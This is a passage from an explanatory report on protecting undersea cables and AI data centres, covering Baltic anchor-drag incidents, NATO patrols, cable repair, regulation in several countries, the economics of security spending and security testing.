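The Yi Peng 3 dragged its anchor for a day and a half over 180 nautical miles (about 330 kilometres), according to Associated Press' *Swedish report finds no evidence a Chinese-flagged ship intentionally damaged Baltic Sea* (2025). The two breaks were about 200 kilometres apart, so one continuous drag can account for both. They happened 18 hours apart, so if somebody had halted the ship as quickly as Finland later halted the Fitburg, it would have stopped almost 15 hours before it reached C-Lion1.

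China's control of the later inspection also limited the evidence. China banned recorded interviews on board, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Swedish probe finds no conclusive evidence of deliberate cable damage* (2025). The Record's *Sweden concludes that it cannot rule out sabotage over subsea cable break* reports that the Swedish investigators worked under time pressure and never obtained surveillance images or the voyage data recorder. A month's delay gives a crew time to repair equipment, delete messages and agree on a story, though nobody has shown that this crew did so.

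Finland contacted the Eagle S at 15:20, when the ship had damaged only Estlink 2. The crew falsely replied that both anchors were up, and the ship went on to break four telecom cables. The first of these broke at 18:04, 2 hours and 44 minutes after the call. If the Eagle S had stopped dragging its anchor two hours after the call, as the Fitburg did, it would have done so 44 minutes before that break. A quick independent check of the crew's answer would have been more useful here than faster detection.

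A year later, Finland took half as long to stop the Fitburg after the first damage. The smaller number of broken cables is weaker evidence of improvement, because the ship also passed over eight lines without breaking them. According to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Suomenlahden merikaapelivaurioista syytetyn kapteenin puolustus*, prosecutors argued that the ship would probably have done more damage if Finland had not intervened, and that losing the gas pipeline would have left Finland without gas within days. The warning about gas is hard to reconcile with the winter of 2023–24, when Finland managed without the same pipeline for about six months.

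### Authority to stop a ship

Finland could act quickly partly because both crews eventually obeyed. *Protecting Critical Undersea Infrastructure in the Baltic Sea* (Burden, 2025) explains that a coastal state risks breaking international law if it boards a foreign ship outside territorial waters without permission. It may have to ask the flag state, which can take so long that the ship's anchor reaches another cable first. Defence lawyers for the Eagle S officers argued that the ship had entered Finnish waters only because the coastguard directed it there.

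An early radio call is useful even if the ship sails on, because the Court of Appeal treated the Eagle S crew's false reply as the point where the accident ended. A crew that has been called also can't easily claim that nobody told them about the anchor. Coastguards should record the call, mention the anchor explicitly and ask the crew how they checked it.

A crew that refuses to stop is a harder problem. About 300 Finnish border guards, soldiers and police practised seizing a ship in September 2026, according to RMF24. Using force can also bring the coastguard into conflict with another state. Paukkunen and Black report that Russia sent fighter aircraft in 2025 to deter Estonian authorities from approaching a shadow-fleet ship.

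### Baltic Sentry and Nordic Warden

In January 2025, NATO launched Baltic Sentry, its mission to watch over undersea infrastructure in the Baltic. It combines warships, aircraft and drones with the coastguards and navies of the countries around the sea. NATO ships mainly watch and report, while national agencies respond within their own territorial waters, according to Naval News' *NATO Builds Baltic Sentry Network Across Region*. Finland has since set up its own maritime surveillance centre, as Tom's Hardware's *US Marines join NATO mission in the Baltic Sea* reports.

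The forces vary from month to month. TechRadar reports that 48 American marines joined in October 2026 with small drones and coastal sensors, after about 40 had served in Finland in February 2025. In June 2025 NATO tested more than 70 uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles for three weeks. Their average availability was 75 per cent for eight hours a day (NATO, 2026). If that means each works six hours in every 24, keeping one on watch continuously would take about four.

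Countries generally pay for the ships they send, so no single budget shows the mission's full cost. NATO says the uncrewed boats in the trial cost a third as much as similar coverage by frigates. Paukkunen and Black suggest replacing the present mission with a smaller, more permanent patrol, because frigates and submarines are needed elsewhere and keeping them occupied with guarding cables would suit Russia. The mission has already had to take on other work. After drones closed Danish airports in September 2025, a German frigate assigned to Baltic Sentry went to Copenhagen, according to Janes.

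Nordic Warden is a separate tracking system run by the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of ten northern European countries. Britain announced in January 2025 that the group had activated it at a headquarters near London. Its software combines AIS with other data to assess the risk from ships entering 22 areas of interest, including parts of the Baltic and the North Sea. If a ship looks suspicious, staff track it and warn the group's members and NATO. The announcement didn't include the system's cost, and outsiders can't judge how well it works without figures for genuine and false alarms.

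### Have the patrols reduced the damage?

A NATO spokesman called the Baltic Sentry mission a deterrent but warned that the threat remained, according to The Moscow Times' *NATO Detects No Malign Damage to Baltic Sea Infrastructure Since January* (2025), published on 15 December. The Fitburg damaged two cables 16 days later. In June 2026 another spokesman said NATO had recorded no significant deliberate sabotage between January 2025 and January 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site European Pravda. That period includes the Fitburg incident, for which a Finnish court later convicted two men of an intentional offence.

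The commander of Latvia's navy similarly said that month that no anchor-dragging or cable damage had occurred in the past year, according to Jauns.lv's *Pēc NATO un Jūras spēku iesaistīšanās Baltijas jūrā beidzot ir apturēta*. But the Fitburg case was less than six months old, and a cable near the Latvian port of Liepāja had been damaged two days after it.

There have been too few incidents to show an improvement. Investigators suspected ships in three events in the 15 months before the launch and in two in the 12 months after it, which is almost the same rate. The ships suspected after the launch were the Vezhen, in January 2025, and the Fitburg, that December.

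The 11 quiet months between those two ships could be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that Baltic Sentry works. If breaks happen at random, the chance of none in a given period is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number expected in that period. Five events in 27 months give an average of about two in 11 months, so the chance of a gap that long is about 13 per cent even if the patrols do nothing. A longer gap, of 13 months, came between the NewNew Polar Bear and the Yi Peng 3, before the mission existed. At the same rate, chance would become an unlikely explanation after about 16 months without an event, when the probability of such a gap falls below 5 per cent.

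Even that test is biased in the patrols' favour, because incidents cluster in winter and a quiet spring and summer would be normal. Finland also began prosecuting crews in 2025, and governments put more pressure on the shadow fleet, so a real fall in damage could have several causes. Nordic Warden started in the same month as Baltic Sentry, so counting incidents cannot separate their effects.

NATO's figures on response times are also difficult to check. UNITED24 Media's *NATO Says Baltic Sentry Helped Slash Russian Undersea Infrastructure Sabotage* reports NATO's claim that it and its members have cut their response time to suspicious incidents from 17 hours to one. An earlier summary, Particle.news' *NATO Says Baltic Sentry Has Stymied Baltic Sea Sabotage*, gives the starting figure as seven to eight hours. Before Baltic Sentry began, Finland had contacted the Eagle S within three hours.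 NATO's one-hour figure is close to the time Finland took to call the Fitburg, but stopping the ship took more than three hours.

The patrols may still be worthwhile, because crews that know they are being watched may secure their anchors better, and a fast response limits the damage whether the cause is carelessness or sabotage. The strongest evidence that protection has improved is that the Fitburg was stopped more quickly, mostly thanks to Elisa and the Finnish authorities.

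### How crews repair a cable

Engineers begin a repair by locating the fault from shore. They can send a pulse of light down the broken fibre and time its reflection. On a long cable, they also use signals from the amplifiers to work out which section has failed. A ship then collects spare cable and sails to the site. After the Fitburg incident, investigators also had to survey the seabed. The Border Guard ship Turva documented the drag mark and a navy mine-hunting vessel helped with the survey, according to The Maritime Executive's *Finland Releases Ship Suspected of Cable Damage as Investigation Proceeds*.

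The repair crew hooks one end of the cable, lifts it on board and tests it. The crew usually has to cut out the damaged section and add new cable, because the two original ends can't both reach the surface. Workers join the glass fibres one by one with heat, rebuild the layers around them and test the link before lowering the cable. C-Lion1 has eight fibre pairs, so a repair with a joint at each end of the new piece requires 32 fibre connections. A joint can take about a day, and the crew may then have to bury the cable again.

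The ship has to hold its position during this work, so a winter storm can delay the repair or force the crew to seal the cable and leave. Crews may also need permits, and one repair can fall under two countries' rules. For example, Finnish prosecutors said the damage to Elisa's cable was partly in Finnish territorial waters and partly in Estonia's exclusive economic zone.

Power cables are much heavier than fibre-optic cables, and every joint has to carry high voltage. Rebuilding the insulation takes longer, and even a little moisture can ruin it. Fewer ships can lift the cable, and the spare has to match the original closely. Preparation can therefore take longer than the main work at sea, as it did for Estlink 2.

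### Ships, skills and European money

Telecom companies have long shared the cost of repair ships and stores of spare cable through regional agreements, so none has to keep its own ship waiting in port. According to Baird Maritime's *Trial begins for Eagle S captain, two others over cable damage incident*, power cables often cross several jurisdictions, which further delays urgent repairs.

Two trade associations told Baird Maritime that the repair fleet serving Europe is ageing, with little new investment, and that shortages of engineers, cable jointers and crews could become a "critical bottleneck". Their members would benefit from public spending on ships and training, but the concern is reasonable because new ships can't repair cables without skilled jointers.

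Sharing repair ships works well for scattered accidents but less well when several cables break at once. If each repair takes ten days and only one ship is available, the last of five cables returns to service after 50 days. With two ships, it takes 30. A data centre owner who has planned for a six-week outage could run out of reserves if only one ship is available, even if every repair goes smoothly. Paukkunen and Black add that owners designed the repair fleet for peacetime, and that repair ships might be attacked in a war.

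The European Commission launched its Cable Security Action Plan in February 2025. Paukkunen and Black describe it as a €1 billion initiative that covers better monitoring, more resilient cables and, in the longer term, a reserve of repair ships. If a ship cost €100 million, the whole sum would buy ten and leave nothing for crews, spare cable or monitoring. An owner planning for next winter cannot count on the reserve, so it should ask which existing ship would repair its cable and how many other customers that ship serves.

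### What carries over to a data centre on land

Early-warning methods used at sea also work well for data centres. The same fibre sensing can detect digging near a buried data cable or footsteps along a fence, and it will produce the same kind of false alarms. The owner should choose a first response that takes little effort, such as turning a camera towards the spot, and send guards only when the footage confirms the alarm. Staff should also check what they are told. If a contractor near a power cable says he has permission to dig, a guard should confirm it with the utility, just as the Finnish helicopter crew checked the Fitburg's anchor.

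Somebody also needs the authority to act on a warning. The owner can order work to stop and ask intruders to leave inside the fence, but the substation outside it belongs to a utility and the road to a local authority. The owner therefore needs to agree in advance who can halt dangerous work there and how to reach that person at night. A joint exercise with the police and the utility would show how long each step takes. The Finnish cases suggest measuring the time until the danger stops, since the Eagle S cut most of its cables after the first call.

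Data centre owners can share spare fibre, switchgear and specialists, as telecom companies share cable repair ships, and the case for pooling transformers is similar. Their agreement should state who gets the spares first if several sites fail at once. It should also name the people who will install them, because trained workers can be as scarce as the equipment.

Stopping a ship at sea can require a foreign government's consent, but police don't need it to stop a digger or arrest an intruder in their own country. A data centre owner therefore has less reason to accept hours of delay. There is also less to watch. A square campus 1 kilometre across has 4 kilometres of fence, while the C-Lion1 cable is almost 300 times as long. With a camera every 100 metres, the campus would need 40 and the cable nearly 12,000, all under water. An owner can watch the whole fence continuously, but the power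 lines and data cables beyond it may run for hundreds of kilometres and need the same selective monitoring as a cable at sea.

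## Who is responsible, and how protection is checked

The owner of an AI data centre shares the work of protecting it with utilities, cable companies, the police, the armed forces and often an AI developer that rents the site. Few countries have one law or agency that covers all of them, so the site can be exposed even when each does its own job well.

### Who protects what

| Party | Usually protects | Common gap |
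|---|---|---|
| Data centre operator | Fence, buildings, power and cooling on the site | Has no authority over the supplies outside |
| AI developer as tenant | Model weights, checkpoints, user data, spare capacity elsewhere | May not see the building's entry and maintenance records |
| Electricity and water companies | Substations, power lines, pumps, treatment works | May not know what depends on a particular line or pump |
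| Cable owners | Cables, landing stations, repairs | Don't know whether a customer's other route shares their trench |
| Police and fire services | Emergency response, arrests | May know little about the site before the first call |
| Armed forces | Defence against air attack | May have to protect other places first |

Contracts settle most questions of responsibility between the operator and its tenants. Bloomberg Government reports that American data centre owners largely set their own physical security requirements, while the companies that use the buildings protect their data, mainly through encryption. Some owners are building their own substations, which gives them control over one of the weakest points.

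Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" in shared data centres. Users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator has to guard against tenants running harmful programs. Each has reasons to keep the others out, which could be dangerous in an emergency. The contract should therefore specify who may access a tenant's racks during a fire and who may cut their power.

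Water is often the least protected supply. According to the American Security Project, most water systems that serve large American clusters of data centres belong to towns or rural cooperatives with few computer specialists, and no federal body is responsible for the overlap between water and computing. In November 2023, Iranian hackers broke into a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced staff to run the system by hand. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes an October 2026 attack that raised the temperature of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets. Neither target was a data centre, but data centres also rely on pumps and cooling controllers.

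Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion article for police officers, argues that companies planning a new site discuss jobs, taxes and water with the town but often don't ask the police chief what officers would need in an emergency. It gives no figures on how common this is. A tour of the site and an agreed list of contacts would help fix the problem and take only a day.

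The American Security Project points out that no American legal framework defines what protection the government owes to privately owned American data centres in other countries, or who is liable if a war disrupts them.

### American rules

No general American law sets rules for how private owners must protect AI data centres against physical attack. *SP 800-239*, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson for NIST, concludes that no established standards or guidelines exist specifically for AI data centres. Public comment on the draft closed on 25 September 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since. Even a final version would be voluntary for private companies.

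The draft compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidelines, to identify threats that are new or more serious. It lists stolen models, corrupted training data, altered hardware and tenants who spy on one another. It also counts AI agents as possible insider threats, because they can act on their own within the company's systems. Some threats are partly physical. A tenant could deliberately run work that strains the power or cooling, and training across several sites depends on long-distance links where someone could intercept the data.

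Guo and Tomlinson recommend that operators verify every request, even one from inside the network, and keep detailed logs. They also recommend that a person approve critical actions, that training jobs be able to continue after a fault, and that security checks run from the design stage onwards. These measures are sensible for the computing systems, but the draft does not cover the site itself, so a company could follow all of them and still lack basic physical protection such as a fence.

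Some binding rules cover part of the problem:

- **Government computing.** Cloud services that host federal systems must meet the physical security requirements of FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme. A separate law sets requirements for federal agencies' own data centres, but Udinmwen (2026), in *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires*, reported in June that it was about to lapse with no sign of a replacement.
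- **The grid.** A standard called CIP-014 requires the owners of the most important high-voltage substations to assess the risk of physical attack, write a security plan and have an outside expert review it. It applies only where the loss of a substation could destabilise the wider grid, so one that mainly supplies a single campus may fall outside it.
- **Foreign influence.** WilmerHale lists government reviews of foreign investment, limits on foreign access to sensitive data and export controls on chips. These rules affect who may own, supply or use a site more than how the owner guards it.

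State data centre laws have mostly dealt with concerns other than physical security. For example, the seven that California's governor signed on 21 September 2026 cover reporting, electricity and water use, environmental reviews and the sharing of grid costs, according to The National Law Review's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Data Centers* (2026).

The United States divides its critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with a lead agency. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that a 2024 presidential memorandum recognised data centres as a critical part of that infrastructure. The American Security Project objects that the memorandum did not make them a separate sector, so several agencies share responsibility and none leads. It wants the president to make AI data centres the seventeenth sector. That would at least make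 clear which agency an owner should contact, but Britain's experience suggests that designating data centres as critical infrastructure does not in itself create a duty to protect them.

### Britain, the European Union and Singapore

Britain added data centres to its list of critical national infrastructure in September 2024, as part of the communications sector. A minister later said that their loss could severely disrupt essential services or harm national security, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). The listing makes it easier for owners to get government advice and help in a crisis, but it does not set a standard for fences, guards or backup power.

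The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would place binding duties on data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for its own needs, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them. The bill's definition of a data centre service includes the electricity supply, cooling and security systems. But the bill is mainly about protecting networks and computers, so later regulations and guidance will determine how far Ofcom could require stronger walls or more guards.

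The bill was not yet law in October 2026. It had reached one of its last stages in the House of Lords, and the government proposed another amendment on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

The European Union's NIS2 directive, which the British bill partly copies, already requires data centre service providers to protect their computer systems and the physical surroundings of those systems. A more detailed regulation from 2024 covers backup utilities, fire and other physical threats, and perimeter control. Companies must send a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A compromise of physical access to the data centre counts as a serious incident, even if all the computers keep running.

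NIS2's rules for data centre services may not cover a developer that trains AI models on its own campus. The preamble says that a company's own data centre, used only for its own purposes, does not count as a data centre service. The developer might come under other rules if it sells cloud services from the same site. The British bill would cover such a campus because the site would meet the bill's 10-megawatt threshold.

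A second European directive, on the resilience of critical entities, is much more explicit about physical security and mentions fences, barriers, perimeter monitoring and background checks. It exempts digital infrastructure, including data centres, from most of these duties because NIS2 already covers that sector. But it still matters to a data centre's owner because it can apply to the electricity company that supplies the site. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to choose which companies the directive covers. The main duties begin ten months after a company receives notice, which means many of them will not apply until 2027.

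The EU's Cable Security Action Plan is not a law, so it does not require cable owners to bury their cables deeper or data centre operators to buy a second route.

Singapore has gone further than any of these. Its parliament passed a bill on 7 October 2026 that requires large data centres to hold a licence. The licence conditions will cover physical security and recovery from fire, flood and power cuts, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres are large enough to need a licence. The regulator can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of its turnover in Singapore.

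| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What it requires of physical security |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-239 (US) | Draft, voluntary | Nothing on the site or buildings |
| FedRAMP (US) | Binding for federal cloud services | Physical protection of the sites used |
| CIP-014 (US) | Binding on owners of key substations | Risk assessment, security plan, outside review |
| Critical infrastructure listing (UK) | In effect since 2024 | No set standard |
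| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Before Parliament in October | Would cover power, cooling and security systems |
| NIS2 (EU) | Binding, with exceptions for in-house sites | Backup utilities, fire protection, perimeter control |
| Critical entities directive (EU) | Binding on chosen companies, many from 2027 | Fences, monitoring and background checks, but mostly not for data centres |
| Cable Security Action Plan (EU) | Policy and funding | No duty on owners |
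| Digital Infrastructure Bill (Singapore) | Passed in October | Licence conditions on security, fire, flood and power cuts |

### Why operators may spend too little

Suppose a site earns $100 million a month and has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of an attack that closes it for six months. The expected loss of revenue is:

0.005 × 6 × $100 million = $3 million a year

An owner who counts only this loss would pay up to $3 million a year to remove the risk, or $1.5 million to halve it. Counting repairs and lost equipment would raise both amounts, but the owner would still leave out most of the harm to other people.

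If hospitals, banks and other customers depend on the site, the country might lose far more than the owner. At ten times the owner's loss, or $6 billion, the country's expected loss would be $30 million a year. A security programme that removed the risk for $8 million a year would be well worth the money for the country, but not for the owner, whose own expected loss is $3 million a year. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality.

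Contracts rarely close this gap. Cloud companies usually compensate customers for an outage by discounting their bills rather than paying for lost business. Lee gives the example of a five-hour Amazon outage in 2021, which cost Amazon $34 million in revenue, not counting its customers' losses.

Even so, concern about physical attacks is growing. The American Security Project cites a survey in which 61 per cent of data centre professionals named physical security as a leading threat, up from 40 per cent in 2024. But a security manager still has to persuade a finance director to pay for guards every month to protect against an attack that may never happen.

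Governments can narrow the gap by setting minimum standards or by paying for protection that mainly benefits the public. In the example, a subsidy of $5 million a year would reduce the owner's share to $3 million, the most it would be willing to pay. Large customers can also demand better protection in their contracts. IAPS argues that a recognised standard would help, because a well-protected company could use it to prove the quality of its security to customers, investors and insurers.

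### The case against heavy requirements

Strict rules can also do harm. If a security review delays the example site's opening by one month, the owner misses $100 million in revenue, as much as it would expect to lose to attacks in 33 years. Even by the country's larger estimate of the risk, that is more than three years of expected losses. Much of the revenue may only be delayed, but in a fast-moving industry the owner can also lose customers by starting late.

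Fixed compliance costs favour large firms. A cost of $5 million a year per site would take 0.4 per cent of annual revenue at a site earning $1.2 billion, but a quarter at one earning $20 million. Small operators might sell up or never enter the market, so rules meant to make each data centre safer could leave a country relying on fewer of them. The American Security Project warns that overlapping rules already slow construction and concentrate the market, which creates single points of failure for the whole country.

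Companies can also build elsewhere. Members of Singapore's parliament asked whether the new law would drive investment to neighbouring countries, though all of them supported the law. In Britain, Microsoft has asked the government not to regulate the same site twice, once as a data centre and again as part of a cloud service.

These objections apply more to slow and duplicated procedures than to protection itself. The American Security Project estimates that the extra cyber and physical defences American AI data centres need by 2030 will cost about $2 billion, or 0.4 per cent of the $500 billion it wants the country to invest in AI computing. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that delay is a bigger problem than the expense. Regulators can limit delay by exempting small sites, setting deadlines for their own decisions and publishing requirements before owners order equipment.

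### Walk-throughs and red teams

A walk-through is one of the cheapest ways to check whether a written security plan works in practice. Experts who did not design the site inspect it with the drawings in hand, looking for doors that staff prop open, cameras with blocked views and equipment that a recent building project has left exposed. They should also visit at night and at weekends, when there are fewer staff.

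In a red-team exercise, the owner hires people to try to get past its defences as attackers would. CISA has run such tests on critical infrastructure and repeatedly found exploitable weaknesses in industrial control systems, according to the American Security Project. At a data centre, the rules should forbid anything that could injure people or stop cooling, and name someone who can halt the exercise at any moment.

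Everyone with authority over a site has to approve a break-in test. In September 2019 two professional testers entered a courthouse in Iowa at night under a contract with the state's court administration. The county sheriff did not know about the contract and arrested them, and prosecutors dropped the charges only months later. A data centre can have the same problem if a tenant orders a test without telling the landlord, or if neither tells the police.

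Stopping the intruders in a few tests is little proof that a site is secure. If intruders succeed 45 per cent of the time, the site will still stop all five attempts in about one of every 20 five-test series. The owner will usually learn more from the weaknesses the test team finds than from how often the team gets in.

### Failover drills and joint exercises

Bloomberg Government reports that companies have had few real opportunities to practise failover, which means switching from one facility to another after a failure. A drill should measure how long each service takes to return and how much recent work is lost. If the plan is to resume training within four hours, and copying the latest 14-terabyte checkpoint takes three, only one hour is left to find free chips, start the software and check the result.

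Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance on disruptive cyberattacks in October 2026, which HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) summarises. The guidance separates restoring basic operations from the longer work of rebuilding. The same order suits a recovery drill after a simulated fire, because a team that first restores logins, alarms and one small service will find missing passwords and broken links before it tries to move everything.

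Backup generators show why component tests are not enough. If each of 20 generators starts successfully 98 per cent of the time, all 20 start together only 67 per cent of the time. If the site needs only 18 of them, the chance of having enough rises to 99 per cent. This calculation assumes that the generators fail independently, but contaminated fuel could stop them all. Only a test of the whole system on its stored fuel is likely to reveal that problem.

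Exercises with the emergency services test how well they and the operator coordinate. Police1 suggests an exercise that combines a credible threat with an unexplained outage at the same site. In that scenario, police want to secure the building, firefighters want to check for hazards, and the operator wants its engineers back inside. The participants have to decide who can authorise entry and how to share information without exposing customers' data or harming the investigation.

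### Supplier audits and incident reports

Operators can't test every supplier, so they often rely on certificates and audit reports. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 is a report in which an auditor assesses a company's controls. Both can cover physical access, but the buyer should check which buildings and services the auditor examined. A supplier's certificate may cover its head office but not the warehouse where it keeps the data centre's spare parts.

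The Foundation for American Innovation includes both among the common standards that fall short for AI data centres, but they still help find poor basic practices. The operator should also reserve the right to visit critical suppliers at short notice, inspect subcontractors and see proof that the supplier has corrected earlier faults. Guo and Tomlinson warn that audits traditionally record a single moment, while an AI data centre changes constantly, so they recommend continuous automatic checks as well.

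Incident reports let owners learn from attacks on other sites. If each site faces a serious break-in attempt once every 50 years on average, the owner of a single site may never see one, but an industry with 100 sites will average two a year. IAPS wants companies to share near misses with governments too, and notes that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker had acted alone. HSF Kramer says the British government is also considering how to collect reports of near misses.

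The United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but the detailed rule was still unfinished in June 2026, according to the American Security Project. The law might not cover physical incidents, such as a cut fence or a drone over the chillers. Another law, which protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

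### Signs that protection is failing

| Warning sign | Why it matters | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has restored a backup | The copy may be incomplete or unreadable | Restart a real job from it at another site |
| Generators run only without load | They may fail when the site needs full power | Test them with the site's normal demand |
| Redundant routes share one trench | One digger can cut both | Walk both routes with the suppliers |
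| Every exercise succeeds | The tests may be too easy, or staff may know the date | Use outside testers and vary the time |
| The same fault appears in each audit | Nobody has the money or authority to correct it | Give each fault an owner and a deadline |
| Staff disagree about who can cut the power | They will lose time in a fire | Ask each shift separately |

To check whether two cables share a trench, the owner can ask both suppliers to mark their routes on the ground in paint on the same day, and then walk the routes. If the painted lines meet, the cables share a route.
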